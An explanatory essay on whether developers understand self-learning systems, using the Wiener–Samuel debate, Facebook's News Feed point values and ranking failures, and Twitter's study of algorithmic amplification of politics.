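# When developers no longer understand their self-learning systems

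## What self-learning systems are and what their developers can fail to understand

A self-learning system is a computer system whose rules come from data and can change after release without a person writing the change. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which chooses and orders the items each user sees in a news feed or video app, usually by predicting how the user will react. Profiling systems use data about people to score their predicted risk or behaviour. Welfare offices, border police and lenders use these scores to decide whom to check or turn down. Large language models, which produce text, also take their rules from data, although many stay fixed between versions.

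Developers of self-learning systems sometimes admit that they cannot explain them. Chris Volinsky worked on one of the leading entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Years later, an essayist writing in Eurozine, a network of European cultural magazines, asked him about a report that his team's program had become a black box. Volinsky confirmed it. He said the final program combined more than 800 models, with "No way to comprehend that fully." Such an admission can mean several things, only some of which excuse the developer. An engineer may not know what the trained software computes, may know that but be unable to say why it turned down a particular applicant, or may never have checked.

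### Written rules and learned rules

In an ordinary program, a person writes each rule. The Eurozine essayist wrote such a program in 2008 for a Twitter bot that was meant to follow back its followers but ignore spammers. The code checked a few things about each account: whether more than 17 of its last 20 tweets contained a link, whether none of the last 20 were replies, and whether its description contained words like "free" or "credit". Each yes added a point, each no subtracted one, and an account with three or more points counted as a spammer. Anyone who reads code can follow these rules, and anyone can ask the author why the limit was 17, though the author may have chosen it only because it seemed about right.

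A learned version can start from the same questions without fixing their importance in advance. The programmer collects accounts already known to belong to spammers or honest users, and a training procedure adjusts a number for each question, its weight, until the weighted total separates the two groups as well as it can. The programmer chooses the questions, the training procedure and the objective, but nobody writes the weights. The objective is the quantity that training increases, which here is the share of accounts sorted correctly. It is usually a measurable stand-in for what the owners want. In a large model, training also forms the intermediate questions, and there are millions of weights or far more.

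Social media feeds went through the same change. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, which describes the industry as of about 2022, starts with feeds that put the newest post first, then moves to hand-written rules (if Nicole has liked Dia's posts more than anyone else's, show her Dia's latest post first). These rules rely on developers' guesses about what people like, and each extra rule helps less and makes the code harder to maintain. So the large platforms turned to models trained on past behaviour. On this account, they got better predictions from systems that were harder to understand, and the trade-off was visible when they made it, which bears on any later claim that the opacity came as a surprise.

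### Fixed, retrained and continuously learning systems

Some systems are trained once and keep the same weights after release, however many people use them. Others are retrained, which means staff fit the model again on newer data, either on a schedule or when they choose to. The model doesn't change between retrainings, and if staff have kept the old version, they can compare it with the new one and go back to it. In online learning, the weights change after every new example or small batch, so the system that staff test in the morning is slightly different from the one people use in the afternoon. Journalists and scholars loosely call all three kinds "self-learning", though strictly the term fits only systems that are retrained or learn continuously. A fixed model can be just as hard to understand, but it doesn't change while people study it.

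One of the earliest learning programs worked in all three ways. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that Arthur Samuel wrote for the IBM 704. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up terms, such as how freely the pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time and set the weights itself. It learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta.

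Alpha learned online. After every move it compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with the score it now reached by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the terms that had counted in the position's favour tended to gain weight. A term that ranked as the least useful eight times went to the back of a reserve list, and another replaced it. In a first series of 28 games, the program replaced 29 terms this way. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's only if Alpha won or was ahead at the end, which is a simple form of retraining. For tests, Samuel switched off the learning, which made Alpha a fixed system.

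Samuel did not let the program change the term that measured its lead in pieces. He noted that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would play to lose, and learning would only make it better at losing. He kept control of the objective, while nearly everything the program used to pursue it changed.

### Four kinds of understanding

The developer of an email service's junk filter knows its code. She also knows that its training data are messages that users have marked as junk or moved out of the junk folder, and that its objective is to match those marks as often as possible. She therefore has complete design understanding, which is knowledge of a system's code, data and objective.

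She may still lack mechanism understanding, which is knowing what the trained model computes to get from input to output. The filter holds weights for several hundred thousand words and combinations of words, and she can print them all without being able to say what they compute together. She may also lack case explanation, which is being able to say why the model produced one particular output. When a customer complains that a letter from his landlord went into the junk folder, she can't tell him why.

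Effect prediction is the ability to say beforehand how the system will affect the people and institutions around it. Suppose the filter works so well that customers stop opening their junk folders. They no longer rescue the messages it misfiles, so the next training run treats those messages as correctly filed, and the filter grows more confident in its mistakes. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's outputs shape the data from which it next learns. The developer could not have foreseen the problem from the code or the weights alone, because the cause lies in what customers do.

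A developer can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others, and some take less work to get. The developer could delete one sentence at a time from the landlord's letter and see when it gets through. That would give her a reasonably good case explanation even if she didn't understand the whole mechanism. If she has never tried this, she is ignorant in a different way from someone who tried and failed.

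A stated reason, however, need not be a case explanation. The Eurozine essayist describes bird-recognition software from 2016 that could report that the bird in a photograph was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. One model identified the bird, and a second model took the name and picked a description that people would understand. The description was true of the bird but had almost nothing to do with how the software had identified it. An operator with something to hide could produce such sentences just as easily, and the listener would not know that an explanation was still missing.

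### Who cannot find out, and why

A system is opaque to someone who needs to know how it reaches its outputs but cannot find out, so opacity depends on who is asking. In her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or agency hides how its system works to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of skill, since most citizens and judges can learn very little from published code. The third, which Burrell thought peculiar to machine learning, comes from its scale. A trained model combines many inputs in whatever way serves its objective, and the result need not match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may be unable to follow it.

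Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or hired experts make up for lack of skill, but neither makes the model smaller. Scale is the only one of these three obstacles to understanding that a skilled developer with full access cannot escape, which makes it a convenient excuse. A company that tells a regulator "nobody can understand these models" may be right about the weights but may still be withholding things it understands perfectly well, such as the objective, the training data and the results of its own tests. Brookings concludes that, because of scale, outsiders learn little from reading a recommender's code or weights and would do better to ask for its outputs, meaning what it shows to which users. A company can provide those outputs however complex the model is.

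### Three ways to lose understanding

**Rules stored as numbers nobody wrote.** The difficulty does not need a large model. Suppose that a lender scores applicants from two yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 and 0: whether the person has a permanent job (x₁) and whether a salary reaches their account every month (x₂). The score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that training has to find. A score of 1 means a loan and a score of 0 a refusal. The lender has records of 10,000 past customers. For 9,990 of them the two inputs are equal, and the customers with two ones repaid while those with two zeros did not. For the remaining ten the inputs differ. Five of these turned out as the first input would suggest and five as the second would.

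One training run puts all the weight on the first input, giving weights of (1, 0), and the next puts it all on the second, giving (0, 1). Both models get 9,995 customers right, an accuracy of 99.95 per cent. Some training methods keep only one of two near-duplicate inputs, and a random starting point or a few new records can determine which one. Then a temporary worker applies who has no permanent job but a regular salary, so her inputs are (0, 1). If the lender is using the first model, her score is 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 and she is refused. If it is using the second, her score is 0×0 + 1×1 = 1 and she is accepted.

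The developer can easily read both weights and explain the refusal, since the model's decision depends only on permanent jobs. But she cannot explain why it uses jobs rather than salaries, because neither the data nor any person supplied a reason. In a real model, thousands of inputs overlap in this way, and there are too many weights to read. Brookings puts Facebook's news feed model at 12 trillion parameters, the general name for such learned numbers, against 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, since most parameters in recommendation models are typically in look-up tables with entries for individual users and items, and any one recommendation uses few of them. But even a small fraction of 12 trillion is too many to read. Interpretability research exists because of this problem. It tries to recover mechanism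 understanding from a trained model, and has so far done so for parts of some models.

**Change after release.** Suppose the lender retrains its model every month, and in June the weights flip from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The model's measured accuracy stays the same, but the temporary worker who was refused a loan in May would now get one, even though nothing about her has changed. An explanation of the May model is now out of date. Recommender systems have this problem constantly. According to Brookings, their suggestions become outdated unless the owners retrain them often on recent data, retraining may change how they behave, and the large platforms also frequently change the models' design. Researchers who measure how a feed behaves therefore cannot assume that their results will still hold a few months later.

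The developer could detect the flip by running the old and new models on the same 10,000 customers and listing the disagreements, which would give her the ten names within seconds. This method works on a model of any size because it compares outputs and doesn't require reading the weights. For changes between versions, then, "we could not have known" is a weak defense unless the developer can show that she made the comparison. Online learning makes the comparison harder, since there may be no old version to run unless someone decided to save one.

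The way a system changes can also surprise its maker. Samuel wrote every line of his checkers program's learning procedure, but he still had to discover by experiment what it did. Early versions compared new scores with stored scores that older weights had produced, which made the weights swing back and forth. Samuel likened this to the instability of an electrical circuit with long delays in a feedback loop. Once he found the cause, he had the program recompute the stored scores after every change to the weights.

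**Organisations too large for anyone to know the whole.** A trained model is usually one part of a longer chain. According to Brookings, a typical platform first gathers everything it could show a user, removes what breaks its policies, and uses a fast, rough search to narrow millions of items to a few hundred. The large model then ranks those items, and hand-written rules reorder them, for instance so that the user does not get ten videos in a row. If a post reaches nobody, any of these stages may be the reason. Someone who understood the ranking model's mechanism perfectly could still be wrong about the feed. Where separate teams run the stages, there may be no one who understands the whole chain, even if each team understands its own stage. Burrell described secrecy and lack of skill mainly as problems for outsiders, but they then occur inside the company too, because one team cannot see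 another's data and the managers who set the objective cannot read the code.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that developers may not understand their learning programs is nearly as old as the programs themselves. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used IBM's checkers machines as his main evidence. After ten to twenty hours of play, they could beat their programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. He concluded that automatic programming deprives designers and operators of an "effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its results.

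Wiener allowed that people might be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but he argued that a fast machine may finish its task, and do its damage, before they understand it. He thought an off switch would not be enough, because people need information to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. What people now call human oversight, an arrangement in which people can monitor, override or stop a system, has the same problem. It is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

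Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. The press took the reply as reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains pose no threat. Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified" in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

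The two men were mostly defending different kinds of understanding. Samuel had complete design understanding of his program, and he was right that it did nothing outside the procedure he had written. But his 1959 paper says that the correct signs and weights of the terms were "unknown and unspecified" when learning began, so in a plain sense he had not put in the weights the program learned. Wiener overreached when he wrote that these machines had escaped their maker's "completely effective control". Samuel could print the 16 weights on a sheet of paper and return the program to an earlier state by hand. Samuel had the stronger argument about checkers in 1959. Wiener's point about time still holds, and it gains force as the weights multiply and the task changes from a board game to something that cannot be repeated. The philosopher Andreas Matthias later argued that learning machines create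 a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because nobody had enough knowledge or control. Samuel's complaint about man's failings is an early version of the opposite view, that someone did know enough or should have looked.

### Was ordinary software any clearer?

A good objection is that large programs were already opaque when people still wrote every line. The Eurozine essay cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who wrote in 1967 that when several programmers work on one program, each loses sight of the whole. He disputed the claim that a program only does what its programmer told it to do, because "There isn't any one programmer." The essay also cites Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and critic of his own field, who devoted a chapter of a 1976 book to the problem. He observed that teams build big systems over years,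 and that most of the original programmers have left by the time the systems come into use. In 1987 he gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, which he thought nobody could properly comprehend. For comparison, the essay gives more recent figures of some ten million lines for the Firefox browser and roughly two billion for Google.

The objection is largely right, and developers did not fully understand their systems even before machine learning. But self-learning systems differ in two ways. First, someone wrote each line of conventional code, usually for a reason that a colleague might recover from old notes. The choice of (1, 0) over (0, 1) has no such reason behind it. Second, Weizenbaum feared that systems nobody understands would become immune to change, because any alteration might break them. A self-learning system instead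 changes at every retraining, whether or not anybody understands it.

Engineers have also long worked safely with things they do not fully understand. The Eurozine essay describes how aircraft with electronic controls carry two, three or four versions of each critical system, so that two versions that agree can overrule a third. Separate teams write these versions, which run partly on different hardware. Testers check software on rare and awkward inputs without reading its code. A developer who cannot read a model can therefore still be expected to test it.

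Such tests need a right answer to compare with, though, and one is available more often for an aircraft computer than for a recommender. The essayist remarks that if a music service plays a genre to a listener for long enough, the listener may come to like it, and a bad recommendation then becomes a good one. Checking predictions against the listener's later behaviour would count that as a success. To find out how the service has changed listeners' taste, its owner has to decide beforehand that taste is worth measuring, and then compare listeners who received the recommendations with similar listeners who did not.

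## Facebook's News Feed from 2018 to 2022

Facebook measured some of the News Feed's effects on people, and much of that research later leaked. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left in 2021, passed internal posts, memos and slides to the US Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab holds more than 800 of the documents. Anyone with a free account has been able to search them since October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource.

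The Facebook Papers are mostly posts and comment threads from an internal network where anyone could write about anything, sometimes with very little context, as a former member of the company's integrity staff, who work on harmful content, pointed out in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. A remark in a thread is therefore weak evidence of what the company knew, much weaker than an experiment with a control group or a record of a meeting with the chief executive.

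### How the feed scored a post

Facebook called its ranking system "incredibly complex, with many layers" in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021). The basic steps are simpler, and Facebook explains them in a longer article for engineers using an imaginary user called Juan. When Juan opens the app, software collects what his friends, groups and pages have posted since his last login, along with older posts that he missed or that his friends have started discussing. An average user has more than 1,000 candidate posts a day. Integrity checks determine whether any of them need special treatment, and a small, fast model narrows them to about 500.

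Neural networks, which are models built from layers of learned weights, then predict how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a number and adds up the results:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

V is the post's score for Juan at that moment, each Y is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight given to that action. The system sorts posts from highest score to lowest, then makes a final pass to break up runs of similar posts.

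People at Facebook chose the handful of numbers called w here with the help of surveys, unlike the weights inside the networks, which were learned. "Point values" is a better name for these numbers, and they caused most of the trouble that began in 2018.

### The point values of 2018

Likes, comments and reshares fell during 2017, and Facebook's staff did not know why. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz quote a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined." The teams suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would now favour interaction with friends and family, and presented the change as giving up some of users' time on the site for the sake of their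 well-being. Internally, staff also described it as a way to stop the decline.

The new objective was a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had a little over a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should count for. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 that explains how they chose the values. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts those people would write. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. Hagey and Horwitz instead give 30 points for the event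 reply.

Staff used these points to count interactions that had already happened. To raise the count, the feed had to rank posts by the points it expected them to earn. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together the ranking formula from the leaks and Facebook's own descriptions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and arrived at the same weighted sum of probabilities. Suppose that Juan's feed has two candidates, a friend's holiday photo and a friend's post that has started a quarrel about politics. With invented probabilities, the scores come out like this:

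| Action | Points | Photo: probability | Photo: contribution | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| **Score** | | | **0.70** | | **1.55** |

Juan is four times as likely to like the photo, but the quarrel scores more than twice as high, mostly because there is a 4 per cent chance that he will comment on it. The formula does not include whether his comment would be friendly. For weaker ties, Facebook also multiplied the total by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. The quarrel would still rank above his friend's photo if it came from someone who only shares a group with Juan, with a score of 0.775, but would rank below it if it came from a stranger, with a score of 0.465.

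Another component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A post's score could therefore rise because of predicted reactions from people Juan had never met.

### What staff found afterwards

Facebook got some of its predictions right. It had warned that publishers would lose traffic, and many did. Its tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. But data scientists who surveyed users repeatedly that summer found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

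That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. A Facebook researcher looked into it in November and found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this.

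In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change to News Feed had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Other staff who studied reshared posts wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent" among them.

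The ranking changed what people posted, and the models then learned from reactions to those posts, creating a feedback loop. It is harder to say how much the ranking contributed. BuzzFeed, which wanted its traffic back, and political parties that had turned nasty both had reasons to blame an algorithm. Spain was also in a bitter conflict over Catalan independence, which may also have made its politics more hostile. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is true, but the feed could still have made them worse.

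The company's tests are stronger evidence. When staff reduced the effect of downstream MSI on civic and health posts, less false content spread, so the ranking had contributed to its spread. The published documents don't measure how much angrier the ranking made politics.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Facebook's staff knew the point values because they had chosen them, but they could not predict how publishers and parties would respond. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested the new scale three times on a subset of users before launch. Those tests could hardly have revealed these responses. Narayanan points out that experiments on users rely on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's. A Polish party rewrites its posts once everybody has the new feed, not when a small fraction of its readers do, and by then there is no unaffected group to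 compare.

James Barnes, a former employee, similarly told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

But one employee had predicted part of the effect before launch from the point values. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation (Merril and Oremus, 2021), quotes the employee asking in a comment thread whether counting emoji reactions at five times a like would produce a feed with "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (reproduced in Nieman Lab, 2021). Colleagues replied that it was possible, and that the company was working to avoid promoting posts that beg for reactions. The employee was guessing, and nobody could have said how large the effect would be, but the question shows that the risk was visible from the design.

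Facebook could also have asked users better questions. Jenna Burrell, whose three forms of opacity appear above, told Metz that the company's research looked quite limited because the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The surveys had found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added still got 30 points.

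### The fixes that management declined

By the spring of 2019, staff had a fairly good diagnosis and began proposing remedies. One data scientist suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Others wanted to remove downstream MSI, which Facebook did for civic and health content in the spring of 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to go further. In April 2020, after meeting with him, she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The change was meant to fix harm that the MSI metric had caused, but it could launch only if it did not lower that metric much. About sixteen months later, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests of a similar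 change for political content.

Staff also had tools that they reserved for emergencies. A leaked note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a planned month-long test in countries at risk of violence. Three groups, each made up of 1 per cent of users, would each get a different change: slowing posts that spread quickly through reshares, demoting deep reshares, or removing downstream MSI for all content. Another 1 per cent would serve as a control group. According to the note, all three changes already had "proven effects" on misinformation, and demoting deep reshares had worked in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Staff also planned to measure the effect on engagement.

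The rival reading is mostly right for the period after early 2019. Staff understood the cause well enough to build and test remedies, and management weighed those remedies against engagement. The company acted faster when usage was at stake. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a different mix with more video. The outrage memo was written in November 2018, but in December 2019 an angry reaction still counted as much as any other emoji.

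Facebook did make some changes that staff wanted. It cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero. According to Nieman Lab, the company's data scientists found that users afterwards got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The employees who proposed this had also considered how it would look to outsiders, consulting the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

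In early 2021 the company also trained a model, using surveys, to recognise posts that people considered "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker one.

Narayanan is more sympathetic to the engineers because he thinks they have very little control over the effects of such a system. By 2020 Facebook had cut the value of a reshare to 1.5 points, but comments were still worth far more than anything else, and he suspects that this again rewarded divisive posts. (In the worked example, setting the reaction value to zero leaves the quarrel ahead by 1.25 to 0.50.) He may well be right that the repair backfired, though he says nobody can know without more documents. But by his own account, the engineers deliberately kept few controls because they wanted to treat all content alike and expected to learn from the data what users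 want. The lack of control was therefore partly a design decision, and management could have chosen differently.

### Scores without a ceiling

In 2019 staff discovered a much simpler fault in how the system demoted posts. It could halve the score of any post it classified as harmful, which worked for most posts. But scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion, so half the score was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote in a comment quoted by Nieman Lab.

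Suppose the other posts in a feed score between 100 and 1,000. Halving a score of 900 moves a post behind everything that scores between 450 and 900. To bring a score of a billion below 1,000, the system would have to divide it by more than a million. Demotion was therefore weakest for the posts that the system predicted would draw the most reactions, which were also the ones likely to spread furthest. A cap on scores would have solved this, as would a rule that moved bad posts down a fixed number of places.

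The formula given earlier can't produce such a number. No probability is greater than 1, so a post can't score more than the sum of the point values, which is less than 150 for the actions in the 2018 list. The live system must have added or multiplied in something else that outsiders still don't know, perhaps predicted reactions further down the reshare chain.

Facebook's own staff, however, could see the scores, and anyone who knew both the range of scores and the size of the demotion could have found the problem with simple arithmetic. This was a gap in design understanding, which staff could have closed without knowing what the neural networks were computing. It may have lasted because integrity staff focused on demotions while others focused on ranking. If so, it is an example of an organisation too large for anyone to know all of it. The published accounts do not show whether this was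 the cause.

### The ranking failure of October 2021 to March 2022

Demotions failed again two years later. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) draws on an internal report in which engineers called the incident a "massive ranking failure". In October 2021 they noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods should have been losing reach, but their views had risen by as much as 30 per cent worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks but came back several times until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022.

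During the same months, the system also failed to demote Russian state media, which Facebook had promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine, and posts that probably contained nudity or violence. The engineers estimated that the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This figure counts views that might have been affected, so it doesn't mean that half of all users saw something harmful.

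Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the incident but described it more mildly. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. Meta had traced them to a software bug and fixed it. He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics and did not affect posts that met the threshold for deletion. He later added that only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for downranking, but *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) noted that he offered no data.

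The two accounts are compatible. If repeat offenders make up a tiny share of all views, a 30 per cent rise in their audience barely changes a company-wide figure. But Osborne's statement was about Meta's metrics, which may not measure what matters to people who received more falsehoods during a war.

By Meta's account, the failure came from a flaw introduced into the code in 2019, not from learning. The flaw had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Ordinary software has faults like this too. The missing knowledge was again design understanding, since the code did not do what its owners believed it did.

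The system's learning may still have made the bug harder to find. Engineers who see a sudden surge in a feed like this one have to consider new code, retrained models and changes in what users are posting, and this surge kept disappearing before they had an answer. Nobody outside Meta knows what triggered the bug after two years. The engineers discovered that something was wrong by measuring the reach of demoted posts. The public learned about the bug because someone leaked the report. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system this large, and asked how the public would even know about them.

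### What the advertising engineers wrote about data

In a 2021 memo, which Motherboard published in 2022, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over what the company's systems did with data, so they could not confidently promise a regulator that the company would not use a given kind of data for a given purpose. They compared user data to ink poured from a bottle into a lake, where it flows everywhere and nobody can put it back.

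EU data protection law requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. Facebook had already been caught taking phone numbers that people had provided to secure their accounts and using them for friend suggestions and advertising.

The company replied that the memo did not describe its "extensive processes and controls", and that it was inaccurate to conclude from the memo that Facebook was breaking the law. This is a fair point, since the engineers were arguing for a large investment, and people who want a budget tend to describe the problem at its worst. But company representatives also told Motherboard that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data. They described one existing control, a flag that travels with data when a user has opted out of its use for advertising.

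This concerns the advertising systems, so it does not necessarily apply to the feed. But it undermines the first section's assumption that developers at least have design understanding. Design understanding includes knowing the data, and these engineers said they could not trace where the data went. The cause was years of building systems with what they called "open borders" and had little to do with learning. A former employee told Motherboard that the mess was also convenient, because at that scale Facebook could plausibly claim not to know what data it had.

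### What staff and outsiders can see

Facebook's staff once had a tool called "Understand This Post's Ranking". *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked post by an employee who missed the tool after it was gone. It also concludes from the leaks that employees considered ranking too complex to ever get right.

But a partial case explanation is easy, because the last step in calculating a post's score is a sum. For the quarrel in Juan's feed, the tool would only need to show that 1.20 of the 1.55 points came from the predicted chance of a comment. Probably nobody at Facebook could have fully explained why the network put that chance at 4 per cent. That is a question about the network's mechanism, and none of the failures described here depended on the answer.

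Users got a simpler explanation of the ranking through a button that gives some context for why a post appears in the feed. Sethuraman (2019) announced the button in *Why Am I Seeing This?* and said this was the first time Facebook had built information about ranking into the app.

Meta now publishes much more about its feed. Its page *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the steps from gathering posts to ranking about 500 of them, and lists some of the significant predictions with signals that influence each. For example, the system predicts how likely a user is to scroll past a post, based partly on how often the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the last seven days. Some signals are less helpful to users, such as "an embedding to represent the viewer", which is a list of learned numbers that the viewer can't interpret. Meta also warns that the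 models and signals change frequently as the system learns.

The page gives no point values, so someone who had it in 2018 could not have learned from it that a comment counted for thirty likes. Meta's officials told The Verge that they hoped to explain demotions better but feared helping people to game them. That worry is reasonable for the details of how the system detects bad posts, but less convincing for the point values, since publishers and political parties worked out roughly what the feed rewarded within a year or so of the change. Narayanan sees no competitive risk in openness either, because the large platforms' systems are so similar. The page also contains no measurements of which posts gain or lose from the ranking, though Twitter published such measurements for its own feed in 2021.

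## Twitter and X, a feed measured by its owner but not explained

The measurements Twitter published in 2021 came from an experiment it began in 2016, when it started ranking its home timeline with machine learning. Until then, people had seen posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Twitter kept this order for a random 1 per cent of accounts worldwide and compared them with a random 4 per cent that got the ranked timeline. By 2020 the unranked control group had nearly two million daily active accounts.

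*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used the two groups to identify which politicians gained from the ranking. Twitter employed or paid the researchers, which would normally call for caution, but the company had little to gain from the findings.

### How the study defined amplification

The study counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on a person's screen for half a second. The reach of a party's tweets was the number of people who saw at least one of them. Amplification compares that reach in the two groups:

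amplification = (share of ranked accounts reached ÷ share of unranked accounts reached) − 1

Suppose a party's tweets reach 30 in every 1,000 people with ranking and 20 in every 1,000 without it. The amplification is 0.03 ÷ 0.02 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 per cent. Zero means ranking made no difference, and a negative figure means it reduced the party's reach.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. Every major party gained from the ranking, and some more than tripled their reach. In every country except Germany, the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43 per cent and the Conservatives 167 per cent. In the United Kingdom, Labour gained 112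 per cent and the Conservatives 176 per cent. Being in government doesn't explain the gap, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada.

The researchers found no evidence for the common belief that the ranking favours extreme parties. Parties such as Vox in Spain, the AfD and Die Linke in Germany and the National Rally in France generally gained less from it than moderate parties in the same country. This result covers only tweets by elected politicians, so it is weak evidence about angry or extreme posts by everyone else.

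The researchers separately tested links to American news outlets. On one organisation's ratings of media bias, ranking helped partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. A second organisation's ratings gave a somewhat different pattern. These effects were much smaller than those for parties. For example, outlets rated left-wing by the first organisation gained 12 per cent.

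When the researchers measured each politician separately, amplification ranged from below zero to 400 per cent, and they found no significant association with party. This is compatible with a gap between parties because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people without ranking and 200 with it, an amplification of 100 per cent each. If their audiences never overlap, their combined reach rises from 200 to 400, which is also 100 per cent. But if they reach the same 100 people without ranking and two separate groups of 200 with it, their combined reach rises from 100 to 400, or 300 per cent. The gap between parties may therefore come partly from how the ranking spreads a party's tweets over different audiences.

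### Why the experiment could not identify a cause

Because Twitter chose the two groups at random, a large difference in what they saw must come from the ranking. But Twitter could not randomise which politicians were conservative, and conservatives may have written differently or had followers who replied more. The difference between parties may therefore come partly from the parties themselves.

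The ranking also had many parts. Its models predicted likes, retweets and replies from a tweet's topic, the reader's history, the author's past success and the relationship between reader and author. Hand-written rules and other models then adjusted the order. The ranked timeline also included tweets from strangers, for instance because someone the reader followed had liked them. Because Twitter switched all of this on at once, its experiment measured only the combined effect. To find which part favoured conservatives, someone would have had to change one part at a time.

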